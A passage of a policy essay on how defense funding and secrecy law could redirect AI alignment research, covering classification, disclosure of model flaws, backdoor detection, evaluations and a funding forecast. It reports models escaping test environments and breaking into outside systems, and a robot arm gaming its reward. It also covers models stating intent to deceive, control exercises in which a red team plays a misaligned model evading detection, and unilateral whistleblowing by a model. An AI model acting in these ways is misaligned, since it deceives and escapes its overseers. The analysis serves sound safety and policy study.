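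Access to the leading models is harder to price because universities often can't buy it. Studying a model's internal workings requires its weights, or a company's help to run experiments on them. Researchers can use models whose weights are public, but these may not behave like the most capable ones. If no other funder could match the access DARPA offers, Myers's price would be a poor guide because it measures only how scientists respond to larger grants.

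However, DARPA's advantage would depend on the companies, which control access to their models. DARPA would have little to offer beyond its $20 million if the companies gave the same access to academics with philanthropic or civilian grants. But if they preferred to deal with one government program that vetted researchers for them, AI Forge could affect university research far more than its budget alone would.

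## Which alignment findings could become secret

A defense agency can block publication of some of a field's results even if it supplies only a small share of the field's money. Which results it can keep secret depends on the law and on the agreements researchers have signed. A researcher who takes no government money and seeks no patent is free to publish almost anything about AI.

### Five legal routes

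Classification is the strongest tool, but the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) restricts it to information that the government owns, controls or had someone produce. The information must also fall into a listed category, and an official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. The categories could cover a good deal of alignment research, since they include scientific matters related to national security and the vulnerabilities of systems. What protects private research is therefore mainly the condition of ownership or control. (The Atomic Energy Act, Inman's model for controls on codes, lacks this condition.)

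Under the order, officials must not classify information when they have significant doubt about the need, or basic research that isn't clearly related to national security. But the order gives researchers no right to enforce these rules in court. A classified finding normally stays secret for 10 years, and officials can extend this to 25.

A team that set out to do open research can end up with a secret result, even though the 1985 directive on fundamental research tells agencies to decide about classification before they award funding. Under the executive order on classification, if someone working on a federal grant believes a finding needs to be classified, they must protect it and send it to an agency, which has 30 days to decide.

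Publication clauses bind only people who sign them. A clause might give the sponsor 60 days to review a paper, as Leonard Adleman's grant did, or require the sponsor's approval. The rules on controlled unclassified information (CUI) also usually apply to a university or company through a contract. They cover information that someone creates for the government or receives from it.

Export controls apply to everyone, and a conversation with a foreign colleague in an American laboratory can count as an export. The controls mostly exempt published information and fundamental research. A company that sends unpublished technical details to its London office could therefore face more legal risk than a professor who posts the same details online.

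Invention secrecy orders, like the one on Carl Nicolai's voice scrambler, can cover private work that classification can't. They last a year, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), but agencies usually renew them. The Federation of American Scientists (2017) counted 5,784 orders in effect that year. Of the 132 new orders, 39 were imposed on private inventors whose work the government had no stake in. Orders like these may be open to challenge on free speech grounds, but the Federation of American Scientists (2013) knew of no one who had brought such a case.

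Patent secrecy orders are rare. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) reports about 50 a year among 600,000 applications, or one in 12,000. Even with the higher count from 2017, the rate would be about one in 4,500. The orders matter even less in alignment, where researchers usually write papers instead of applying for patents.

| Route | University with a federal grant | Company spending its own money | Researcher without a sponsor |
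|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Yes | No, unless the government gains control of the information | No |
| Publication clause | If the award contains one | If it signs one for access or data | No |
| CUI rules | If the award applies them | Only to information it gets from the government | No |
| Export controls | Mostly exempt if the work is open | Yes, for unpublished work | Yes, for unpublished work |
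| Secrecy order | If it seeks a patent | If it seeks a patent | If he or she seeks a patent |

Companies can also keep a finding secret without any legal order. They may want to protect a product, avoid embarrassment or please a large customer such as the Pentagon. I suspect most secret alignment findings will be kept secret this way. It is also the hardest way for outsiders to detect, because nobody has to issue an order or record a reason.

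### What publication gives an attacker and a defender

The case for at least temporary secrecy is strongest when the finding is a way to make models fail. Suppose a team discovers a kind of request that leads many models to abandon their safety training. Anyone could use the discovery as soon as it was published, so telling the models' developers first would give them a chance to work on a fix. Security researchers often handle software flaws this way.

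How long the secrecy should last depends on where the models are. A company can change a model on its own servers within days, but nobody can recall copies of a model whose weights are public, and a model inside a weapon might not be updated for years. An intelligence agency may also have a reason to prevent a fix altogether, because it could exploit the failure in a rival's models. The NSA's long silence about differential cryptanalysis is consistent with this motive. Without a fix, American models with the same flaw would also remain exposed.

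Tests for dangerous abilities lose their value if developers know the exact questions, since a model can learn the answers in training. Some tests also have secret answers. For example, an examiner has to know a classified weapon design to judge whether a model has worked it out. These are good reasons to withhold the questions, but much weaker reasons to hide what a test measures, how reliable it is or what score counts as dangerous. IARPA's TrojAI program reached a reasonable compromise by withholding its test models and posting the scores on a public leaderboard.

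Research on detecting backdoors, or hidden triggers, in models is harder to divide into public and secret parts. An attacker who can run a detector can keep altering a backdoor until the detector misses it. But publication also helps defenders, because anyone who gets a model from someone else needs a detector, and outside researchers are good at finding where detectors fail. I expect agencies to keep publishing general methods while concealing which detector they rely on and what it misses.

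Interpretability tools that locate a model's safeguards can also help someone remove them. An attacker needs access to the model's internals to do this, so the danger mainly applies to stolen models and those with public weights. Ordinary retraining can already strip many safeguards from such models, so keeping the tools secret would deny attackers fairly little. It would also deprive auditors of one of the few ways to check a model for deception.

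General training methods pose a different problem. A better way to make a model follow instructions works whatever the instructions are, so a hostile army could use it to build more obedient weapons. But a hostile army that loses control of its AI endangers everyone, so the United States might be safer if its rivals had the method too. American officials faced a similar choice in the 1960s over whether to share the technology for locking nuclear weapons.

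### Permissive action links

A permissive action link is a lock built into a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. By 1960 the United States kept many nuclear weapons in Europe, some mounted on allied aircraft. Members of Congress who visited that year were alarmed at how little would stop an unauthorized person from using one. Engineers at Sandia, a weapons laboratory, developed the locks, and in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered them for the weapons assigned to NATO.

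Officials made the idea public but kept the engineering secret. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a speech in December 1962, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. The government did not reveal how the lock connects to the rest of the weapon or how it resists tampering. This division was sensible because the wiring details would mostly help a thief, while a Soviet general who learned that such locks were possible could have his engineers build one, which would make Americans safer.

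Alignment findings may be harder to divide into a part to share and a part to keep secret. Everyone already has the idea of training a model to be honest but lacks a method that works. If the details are what make a finding useful, a government can't share the benefit with a rival while keeping the details to itself. Some safeguards could still be divided this way. For example, an army could announce that its AI agents need two people's approval to use force, but not publish the software that enforces this.

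Secrecy also made it hard to know how well the military used its locks. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that the Air Force had long set the codes for a related lock on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros. The Air Force denied it. Outsiders couldn't check who was right, and they would have the same problem with a secret safeguard on a military AI system.

### What secrecy did to wartime inventors

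The best evidence on the harms of secrecy comes from the Second World War. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023), by the Duke University economist Daniel Gross, examines more than 11,000 American patent applications that the Patent Office placed under secrecy orders during the war. An order stopped examination of the application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention or filing for a patent abroad. The orders were concentrated in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials, and the Patent Office lifted nearly all of them when the war ended.

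Some fields received many more secrecy orders than others, so Gross could compare how firms' patenting changed across them. Firms shifted their patenting away from the fields with many orders, and the effect lasted until at least 1960, about fifteen years after most of the orders ended. Gross also found that secrecy held back the sale of products based on the inventions and that later inventors built less on those inventions. Secrecy does seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, as intended.

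In this case, a restriction rather than a grant redirected the choice of problem. An alignment researcher who saw an agency withhold a colleague's paper on backdoors might well choose another topic, even if the agency released the paper two years later.

The comparison has limits. Patents are an imperfect record of what firms worked on. A secrecy order also delayed an inventor's patent as well as hiding the idea, so some of the effect may come from lost income, which matters less to people who publish their methods for free. But academics depend on publication for jobs and reputation about as much as inventors depend on patents for income. A doctoral student with a secret thesis chapter would have little to show an employer.

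The government kept issuing secrecy orders after the war. *Invention Secrecy Act*, an encyclopedia article, reports that the number of active orders had climbed back to nearly 2,400 by 1951, when Congress made the system permanent.

### The White House's unpublished framework

In June 2026 President Trump's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) directed the government to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order does not authorize officials to require permission before anyone publishes or releases a model, so it gives them no new power to block a paper's publication.

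The government's access comes with confidentiality and nondisclosure terms, which seem meant to protect the companies. If government testers noticed that a model was deceiving them, these terms might also prevent them from publishing the finding, even if nobody classified it.

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the August deadline but did not release it. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, although the framework itself was not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The White House discussed the framework with leading companies on August 4, shortly after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their models had escaped test environments and broken into other organizations' systems.

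The press reported some details. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) described one exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Defense One's headline on Tucker's report (2026), *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, referred to "secret safety measures". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10.

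The documented secrecy covers tests of one dangerous ability and the score at which the government becomes concerned. Withholding the test questions is easy to defend, but when the threshold is also secret, outside researchers can't argue that it is too high or tell whether officials have moved it. The government is not known to have classified any method for making models safer. The private talks with companies may have covered such methods, but the published accounts don't establish that.

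### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The September order renamed AI but left the rules on publication unchanged. On September 29, the day Trump signed it, the White House announced a separate accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They committed to stronger internal security controls, independent safety evaluations and board oversight, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. The accord is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized it as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

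On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force adopted its charter on October 15. The charter gives it until about mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. The task force also agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on AI risk, including "model control and accountability". According to the White House, members did not discuss new laws or rules at the first meeting.

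The task force's plan for incident reports matters most for openness. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic and whose office oversees DARPA, will build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Many of these reports would contain alignment findings, because a model's escape from a test is evidence about how the model behaves.

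We can only infer whether the findings would then become secret. The government could probably classify its own analysis of a report, but I doubt the classification order would let it stop a company from discussing something the company had discovered with its own money. A company might still say less in public once it had told officials privately. It might also say more, since a duty to report leaves less reason to hide an incident. I lean toward expecting companies to say less about failures that a foreign government could exploit, though no evidence so far settles the question.

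Intelligence officials may also gain more say over what the tests measure. In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, expects the national security community to care about whether models can produce classified insights. Nguyen proposes that a national laboratory or similar center help the industry decide what to measure. Tests for classified insights would almost have to be secret, because their answer keys would contain classified information.

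PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing center, one of AI Forge's civilian partners, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. This raises a question about their independence, but it isn't evidence that they have withheld any results.

### Unpublished discoveries about encryption

Two sets of cryptography discoveries that became public within a week of each other show how differently people can handle a dangerous result. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on results an internal Claude model had found about lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist quantum computers. One paper describes a new attack. Outside cryptographers could read it, and they found that it does not break the American standards. On December 3, NIST announced that it remained confident in those standards.

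The other discoveries, still unpublished, concern cryptography now in use. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed they were separate from Anthropic's papers. American officials urged organizations to speed up their switch to newer methods, but saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

Here the governments revealed that a weakness exists but withheld how it works. They were more open than those who kept differential cryptanalysis secret and gave other designers no warning. A warning lets people start replacing their systems, but they have to trust the governments that the replacement is urgent. The secrecy can end once most users have switched, because the details will then do much less damage.

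The legal basis for the silence is less clear. If a government agency made the discoveries, it could classify them. If a company made them with its own money, the classification order alone could not keep it quiet, so secrecy would depend largely on the company's cooperation. A company that found a comparable flaw in the safety training of most leading models would also have to choose whether to keep it secret. An important difference is that while people can eventually stop using an old cipher, anyone who has downloaded a flawed model can keep running it.

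## Which alignment directions would gain and which would be neglected

Secrecy rules apply to findings that already exist. A defense agency can have more influence earlier, when it decides which research to pay for. The cases are too different to yield a formula for predicting those decisions, but they suggest five questions to ask about any line of research:

- Does it remove an obstacle to military use?
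- Can researchers show that it works before the contract ends?
- Would publication help a rival?
- Would someone else pay for it?
- Does it fit a chain of command?

Obstacles, deadlines and command mostly affect what an agency funds and in what form. The possibility that a rival could benefit mostly affects what researchers can publish. How much a topic suffers when the agency ignores it depends on whether anyone else would fund it.

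### Evidence from the cases

Most of the cases fit the idea that defense agencies fund research to remove obstacles. The Navy studied the thermocline because submarines could hide below it, and the Air Force paid for proofs of security because it could not safely share its computers. Particle physics is the main exception, because the Atomic Energy Commission built accelerators partly to keep trained physicists in reserve. Alignment researchers could benefit from a similar motive. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a think tank paper on alignment and national security, recommends giving AI experts security clearances in advance and keeping them on call for a crisis. If the Pentagon wanted the people more than their results, it would have less reason to care what they studied.

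Deadlines clearly changed the work on DARPA's autonomous land vehicle, whose engineers concentrated on whatever the next demonstration required. But ARPA had given AI laboratories money with few objectives in the 1960s, so military funding doesn't have to come with short deadlines. When it does, the effects can spread beyond the funded projects. Widder and colleagues cite a study of natural language processing, the field that gets computers to handle human language. It found that the Pentagon's move from patient funding to a culture of benchmarks affected the whole field's course. (Two of the three also worked on the study they cite.)

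The possible gain to a rival explains fairly well why the Navy classified seafloor maps while seismologists could share earthquake records. It explains recent AI programs less well. DARPA and IARPA released tools and datasets for testing models' defenses even though any rival could use them, presumably because the agencies wanted outside researchers to help.

It is hard to predict whether another funder would support a topic that a defense agency neglects. Statistical speech recognition survived the end of DARPA's program because IBM continued it. But the National Research Council's *Lessons from History* (1999) recounts that IBM and AT&T cut back their early AI programs and turned to more practical topics once marketable results seemed more than a decade away. General Electric started research on virtual reality and soon realized that products were many years off. DARPA kept funding both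 fields. A topic without commercial backers would therefore suffer more from a defense agency's neglect, but the lack of backers is also one of DARPA's usual reasons for funding a topic.

The older cases offer little evidence about command, because an accelerator can't refuse an order. Most of the evidence comes from the last few years, especially the In the Moment program, AI Forge and the January 2026 strategy. Military patrons sometimes pay for unwelcome findings, as with the study of Soviet refugees and the benchmark for drone ethics. Paying for a system that would act against its own commander is a much bigger step, and none of the cases includes a clear example.

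### The forecast

Three of the directions below have had little attention so far. The first is cooperation between AI systems, which concerns how systems with different owners could make and keep agreements. The second is the welfare of AI systems, which concerns whether they have experiences or interests that people ought to respect. The third is verification, which concerns how governments could check one another's compliance with an agreement on AI.

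The table assumes that defense agencies come to spend several times AI Forge's likely budget on alignment. It compares the result with a field that never received that money. "Strong" evidence means at least three recent programs support the entry, and "moderate" means one or two do. "Weak" entries rest on an analogy, a single research challenge or a topic's absence from a list.

| Direction | Likely change in funding | Form the patron would prefer | Risk of secrecy | Evidence |
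|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | Large increase | Defenses that keep a mission going | High for specific weaknesses | Strong |
| Evaluation | Large increase | Evidence for officials who approve systems | High for test questions and thresholds | Strong |
| Interpretability | Increase | Warnings and diagnoses for operators | Low, except for flaws in military models | Moderate |
| AI control | Increase | Containment and correction with little delay | Moderate | Moderate |
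| Intent alignment | Increase | Dependable obedience to authorized orders | Low | Moderate |
| Value learning | Small increase, in a narrow form | Matching a chosen commander | Low | Moderate |
| Scalable oversight | Small increase | Checks on science done by AI | Low | Weak |
| Theoretical work on agents | Little change | Proofs about a working system | Low | Weak |
| Cooperation between AI systems | Little change | Secure teamwork on one side | Moderate | Weak |
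| Verification of agreements | Depends on negotiations | Monitoring that also yields intelligence | High for intelligence methods | Weak |
| Welfare of AI systems | None | None so far | Low | Weak |

These ratings concern what agencies would pay for. The evidence that the money would draw researchers away from other topics is weaker in every row.

Some of the money for robustness would also help with other problems. CNAS notes that many of the tools that can detect enemy tampering with a model can also detect that a model has learned the wrong goal. But better defenses against attackers would not have prevented a failure in one experiment that involved no attacker. People watched a robot arm through a camera and rewarded it for grasping an object, and the arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping.

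AI control should appeal to armed forces because it resembles their precautions against spies. CNAS proposes exercises in which a red team plays a misaligned model. The team gets the access that the model might have, such as the ability to send emails or change code, and tries to do harm undetected. An officer who has dealt with insider threats would need little persuading that these exercises are worth funding.

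The increase for intent alignment is less certain than it looks. CNAS argues that trust will replace capability as the main limit on military AI. A planning system becomes more useful when it connects to command systems, for example, but commanders will hesitate to connect one that might pursue the wrong objective. This is a good reason to pay for alignment, but the Pentagon's buyers had equally good reasons to insist on secure computers and often didn't, and the January strategy puts speed first. (Coefficient Giving funded the CNAS paper, so its concern about alignment is not a sign that defense officials share it.)

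### Tests written for a buyer

Evaluation would probably gain a lot of funding, but a careless buyer could make its results less reliable. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes includes a stated intent to deceive someone. CNAS warns that if officials penalize models for such statements, companies may train the statements out of the reasoning without stopping the deception. This would damage one of the easier ways to catch a misaligned model. Officials could reduce the risk by giving companies credit for finding and reporting such reasoning.

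The companies would also help design the tests. DARPA tells them that AI Forge will let them "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future systems. They know their models best, so it would be foolish to leave them out, but they also have an interest in tests their products can pass.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) raises a different worry, that AI developers are lowering the military's standards. It argues that they have replaced traditional safety methods and terms with vague ones of their own, which speeds up the adoption of military AI but compromises safety. If so, influence also runs from AI research to the armed forces. Alignment researchers might even benefit from a patron that uses the traditional methods. An engineer who certifies an aircraft part has to know how often it may fail, and a defense agency could demand a similar limit on how often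 a model misbehaves.

CNAS points out that the usual tests work for conventional software because engineers can trace its explicit rules, which they can't do with a neural network. Officials could still set a threshold, but perhaps nobody could show that a model met it. An honest agency would then have to restrict the model's use or pay for better methods, though one in a hurry might accept whatever evidence was available.

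### Interpretability for operators

DARPA wants interpretability research to move beyond explanations in routine settings and help people anticipate failures during operations. This resembles what alignment researchers want, but a tool could serve operators well and still miss the failures those researchers care about most. Suppose a model fails in 100 of 10,000 missions and a new tool warns of 95 of those failures. An operator would be very happy with the tool, even if the model was pursuing a hidden goal in the other five.

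DARPA's first list left room for research driven more by curiosity. It suggested using the same tools to extract new concepts from models trained on scientific data. For instance, a model might predict the strength of new alloys better than any theory does, and a researcher could look inside it for the pattern it relies on. This requires an accurate account of the model, because a convenient simplification would be of little use to a chemist. The headings of the second list don't mention this application.

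The narrowing would probably affect universities more than AI companies, which have a commercial reason to continue their own research, as they did during XAI.

### Commanders' values and authorized deception

The Pentagon's AI office defines alignment as a measure of whether models represent "human preferences or values" in what they do, according to CNAS. This leaves plenty of room for value learning, but someone has to decide whose values to use, and In the Moment used those of a trusted decision-maker. Researchers who wanted to learn the values of patients, or of civilians near a target, would have a harder time getting funding from the same source.

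Military customers also need some behaviors that AI companies try to train out. Companies have often aimed for models that are helpful, honest and harmless. An armed force needs a model to withhold facts from users without clearance, mislead an enemy and assist with lawful violence. CNAS considers it harder to teach a model to do these things when authorized without the behavior spreading to other situations.

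A defense agency is more likely than a civilian one to pay for research on models that keep secrets and lie on orders. Some of the results could be useful elsewhere, since a hospital's model also has to keep one patient's records from another. But a model that can lie on orders would be harder to audit, because a tester who caught it lying would have to find out whether someone had authorized the lie.

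CNAS lists "inappropriate whistleblowing" as a possible form of misalignment. Suppose a model that compiles location records concludes that the surveillance is illegal and emails an inspector general. If the model is wrong, it may expose a lawful secret operation, but if it is right, it has done what many people would want a human analyst to do. The word "inappropriate" allows for this difference, but researchers can count a model's reports to outsiders much more easily than they can judge whether each was justified. On a short contract, they would tend to use the count, and the simplest way to lower it is to train the model never to report anyone.

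### Theory, cooperation and welfare

A theorist's chances of defense funding would depend on the kind of theory. DARPA's CLARA program combines machine learning with automated reasoning, in which a computer derives conclusions by explicit logical steps. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* reports that the agency wants strong verifiability and logical explanations. Researchers who can prove properties of such systems would be well suited to apply. A theorem about all goal-directed systems is harder to offer to a program meant to produce software. DARPA also asked universities, as part of its questions about AI Forge, for evidence that their earlier research had led to licenses or military programs, which few theorists could supply.

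The Pentagon has paid for abstract work on agents before. In a 2011 call for basic research, it criticized game theory for describing "emotionless geniuses" rather than average people with emotions. According to Widder and colleagues, it also requested work that year on game theory that could handle imperfect information by modeling deception. Alignment theorists use much of the same mathematics. A defense agency might well support them, though it would probably prefer problems in which the other player is an enemy.

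Research on cooperation between AI systems would also gain, but mainly for systems on the same side. In its first AI Forge list, DARPA asks for protocols that let a team of agents work together when some are untrustworthy, and for incentives that resist manipulation. These could also help agents from rival states, which wouldn't trust each other, but the team in DARPA's challenge shares a mission. Two navies whose drones patrolled the same strait would need a way to show each other that neither was about to attack. One navy can't fully test such a method alone, and it may not want to reveal how its drones make decisions.

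Neither AI Forge list mentions the welfare of AI systems. Research showing that a model had interests would complicate any plan to expend it on a mission, so a military patron has some reason to avoid the subject. The nearest parallel is the Navy's neglect of how underwater sound affects whales. But the UK's two alignment challenges do not mention AI welfare either. It would be unfair to blame the Pentagon for the neglect of this research unless civilian funders were ready to support it.

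### Could verification gain as seismology did?

Project Vela is a precedent for a military agency developing the science an arms agreement needs. Some tools for verifying AI agreements would be useful to a defense agency even without a treaty. DARPA asks in its first list for verifiable records of a system's history from training to deployment. CNAS wants developers to be able to prove claims about how they trained a model without revealing trade secrets, which it says would also help the United States reassure other countries.

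In a simple version, a developer would publish a digital fingerprint of its training data before training began. An inspector could later check the data against the fingerprint. A buyer could use this check to look for tampering, and a treaty inspector to look for forbidden training. The fingerprint would not reveal a second model trained in secret.

Seismologists had an advantage here, because the waves from a bomb test cross borders whether or not the testing government cooperates. A data center's electricity use might reveal that it exists, but not what it is training. Inspectors would probably need equipment inside the other country. In 1958, Western experts objected to relying on many seismic stations run by a possible violator on its own territory. Richards and Zavales explain that switching a few wires at most stations would have made an upward first movement of the ground look like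 a downward one, so a bomb could have passed for an earthquake. Monitors attached to AI chips would raise the same suspicion.

Vela shared its records, but according to *Seismograph diplomacy*, the United States did not tell participating countries the seismograph network's full surveillance purpose and presented it as an advance in basic seismology. The records were still useful to everyone. But a government that discovered a hidden purpose in an AI monitor might expel the whole system, so a military sponsor could fund verification and still make it harder for governments to accept.

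Better methods would not guarantee an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union spent 1982 to 1990 renegotiating how to verify two limits on nuclear explosions. *The politics of verification* concludes that the talks showed how people can misuse technical arguments, in this case to promote further testing. An agency that funds verification research also gains experts on the weaknesses of verification, and could call on them to oppose a treaty it disliked.

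Verification seems likely to gain if American officials want to watch a rival's AI programs, with or without a treaty. Most of the money would then go to methods that work from outside the rival's country. Mutual inspection would depend much more on serious negotiations.

### Other explanations

Companies already have reasons to neglect some of these topics. CNAS argues that AI developers compete too hard to spare much talent or computing power for problems that might arise later. They gain even less from treaty verification than from other alignment research. If such topics stayed small after defense money arrived, the money might not be the cause. University groups with philanthropic support would be a better test, because they can choose topics that companies ignore. If they dropped value learning after winning defense grants, while similar groups without such grants continued, redirection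 would be the likelier explanation.

Defense money could also simply enlarge the field. Kevles wrote that defense patronage led to a "diversification" of physics. Stuart Leslie, by contrast, concluded that the military "set the paradigm" for postwar science in many disciplines, as *Science policy and the Cold War* (2017) recounts. Both can be true, since every branch of a field can grow while the patron's problems become the model of good work. For alignment as a whole, growth seems the better prediction, because defense agencies would supply a small share of the money, but Leslie's view fits a university group that depends on DARPA for computing power and access to models.

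Researchers' preferences would limit the shift. CSET found that AI professionals who avoided Pentagon projects were most often uncomfortable with how the Pentagon would use the technology, or worried about causing harm. They were more willing to take money meant only for basic research. Others welcome military involvement, and *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* calls the program a crucial step toward getting alignment research into government and military use. Researchers who distrust military operators would probably keep working on their own topics with other funders' money, but would then be absent from the programs whose assumptions they question.

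Defense managers might also fund riskier work than other patrons do. ARPA did so in the 1960s, and AICRAFT asked for ideas that an ordinary funder would not support. But several later Pentagon calls excluded deep learning. A manager with broad discretion can fund an unpopular idea or exclude a good one. This makes the forecast for theory especially uncertain, since one sympathetic manager could support a large part of such a small field. A single manager could do less for research on models that refuse lawful orders, because the Pentagon's leaders firmly oppose suppliers' limits on lawful use.

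### Terms that would reduce redirection

The best evidence for letting researchers help set the goals comes from *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024), which examined the Air Force's grants to small businesses. In conventional competitions, the Air Force asked for something specific, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. After 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

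Three evaluators scored each proposal, and the resulting ranking determined who won. Firms just above the cutoff were probably much like those just below it, so the award is the most likely cause of later differences between them. The main comparison covered 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won before.

| Later outcome | Effect of winning an open award | Effect of winning a conventional award |
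|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside the grant program | 11.4 percentage points more likely | No positive effect |
| Venture capital investment | 12 points more likely | No positive effect |
| A patent | 8.9 points more likely | No positive effect |
| Another award from the same program | No effect | More likely |

Open competitions attracted younger firms, but this doesn't seem to explain the result. Open awards also helped firms that had previously entered conventional competitions, and conventional awards did increase patenting when their topics were less specific. (Rathje worked for the Air Force, and Howell was an unpaid government employee for the study.)

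Small firms that develop products differ greatly from alignment theorists, and patents can't show whether a science has changed direction. The result still weakens the argument that a defense agency must define a problem narrowly to get something useful. DARPA could reserve part of AI Forge for questions that researchers propose, and let them help choose how to measure success. The Air Force has aimed to spend 80 percent of its small-business budget on open topics. Its evaluators still pick the winners, so the patron keeps considerable influence even in open competitions.

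Having several patrons helps if each decides separately what to fund. The National Research Council credits the variety of federal agencies with ensuring that American computing research covered many approaches. The National Science Foundation, AI Forge's civilian co-sponsor, could run its own competition, with its own reviewers, for topics that the program's shared list leaves out.

A guarantee of publication should be in the contract before the research begins. According to Widder and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon gets 42 percent of its research funding from the Pentagon and by default requires such funding to leave researchers free to publish. But the university allows restricted research in semi-autonomous units and, by exception, in academic ones. For alignment, a good guarantee would cover failed tests as well as successful ones and set a short time limit on any security review. It could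 not override a secrecy law, and it would not protect the choice of topic, since Vela redirected some research that seismologists were free to publish.

Theorists would also need grants longer than the one year AI Forge offers. The Pentagon's Vannevar Bush fellowship for "blue sky" research might suit them better, though its stated aims include training students for the "defense workforce".

Better terms would help researchers who already have something to offer a defense agency, but would not give the agency much reason to pay for systems that refuse a confirmed order or for research on the values of people outside its command. Foundations or civilian agencies would have to support that work.
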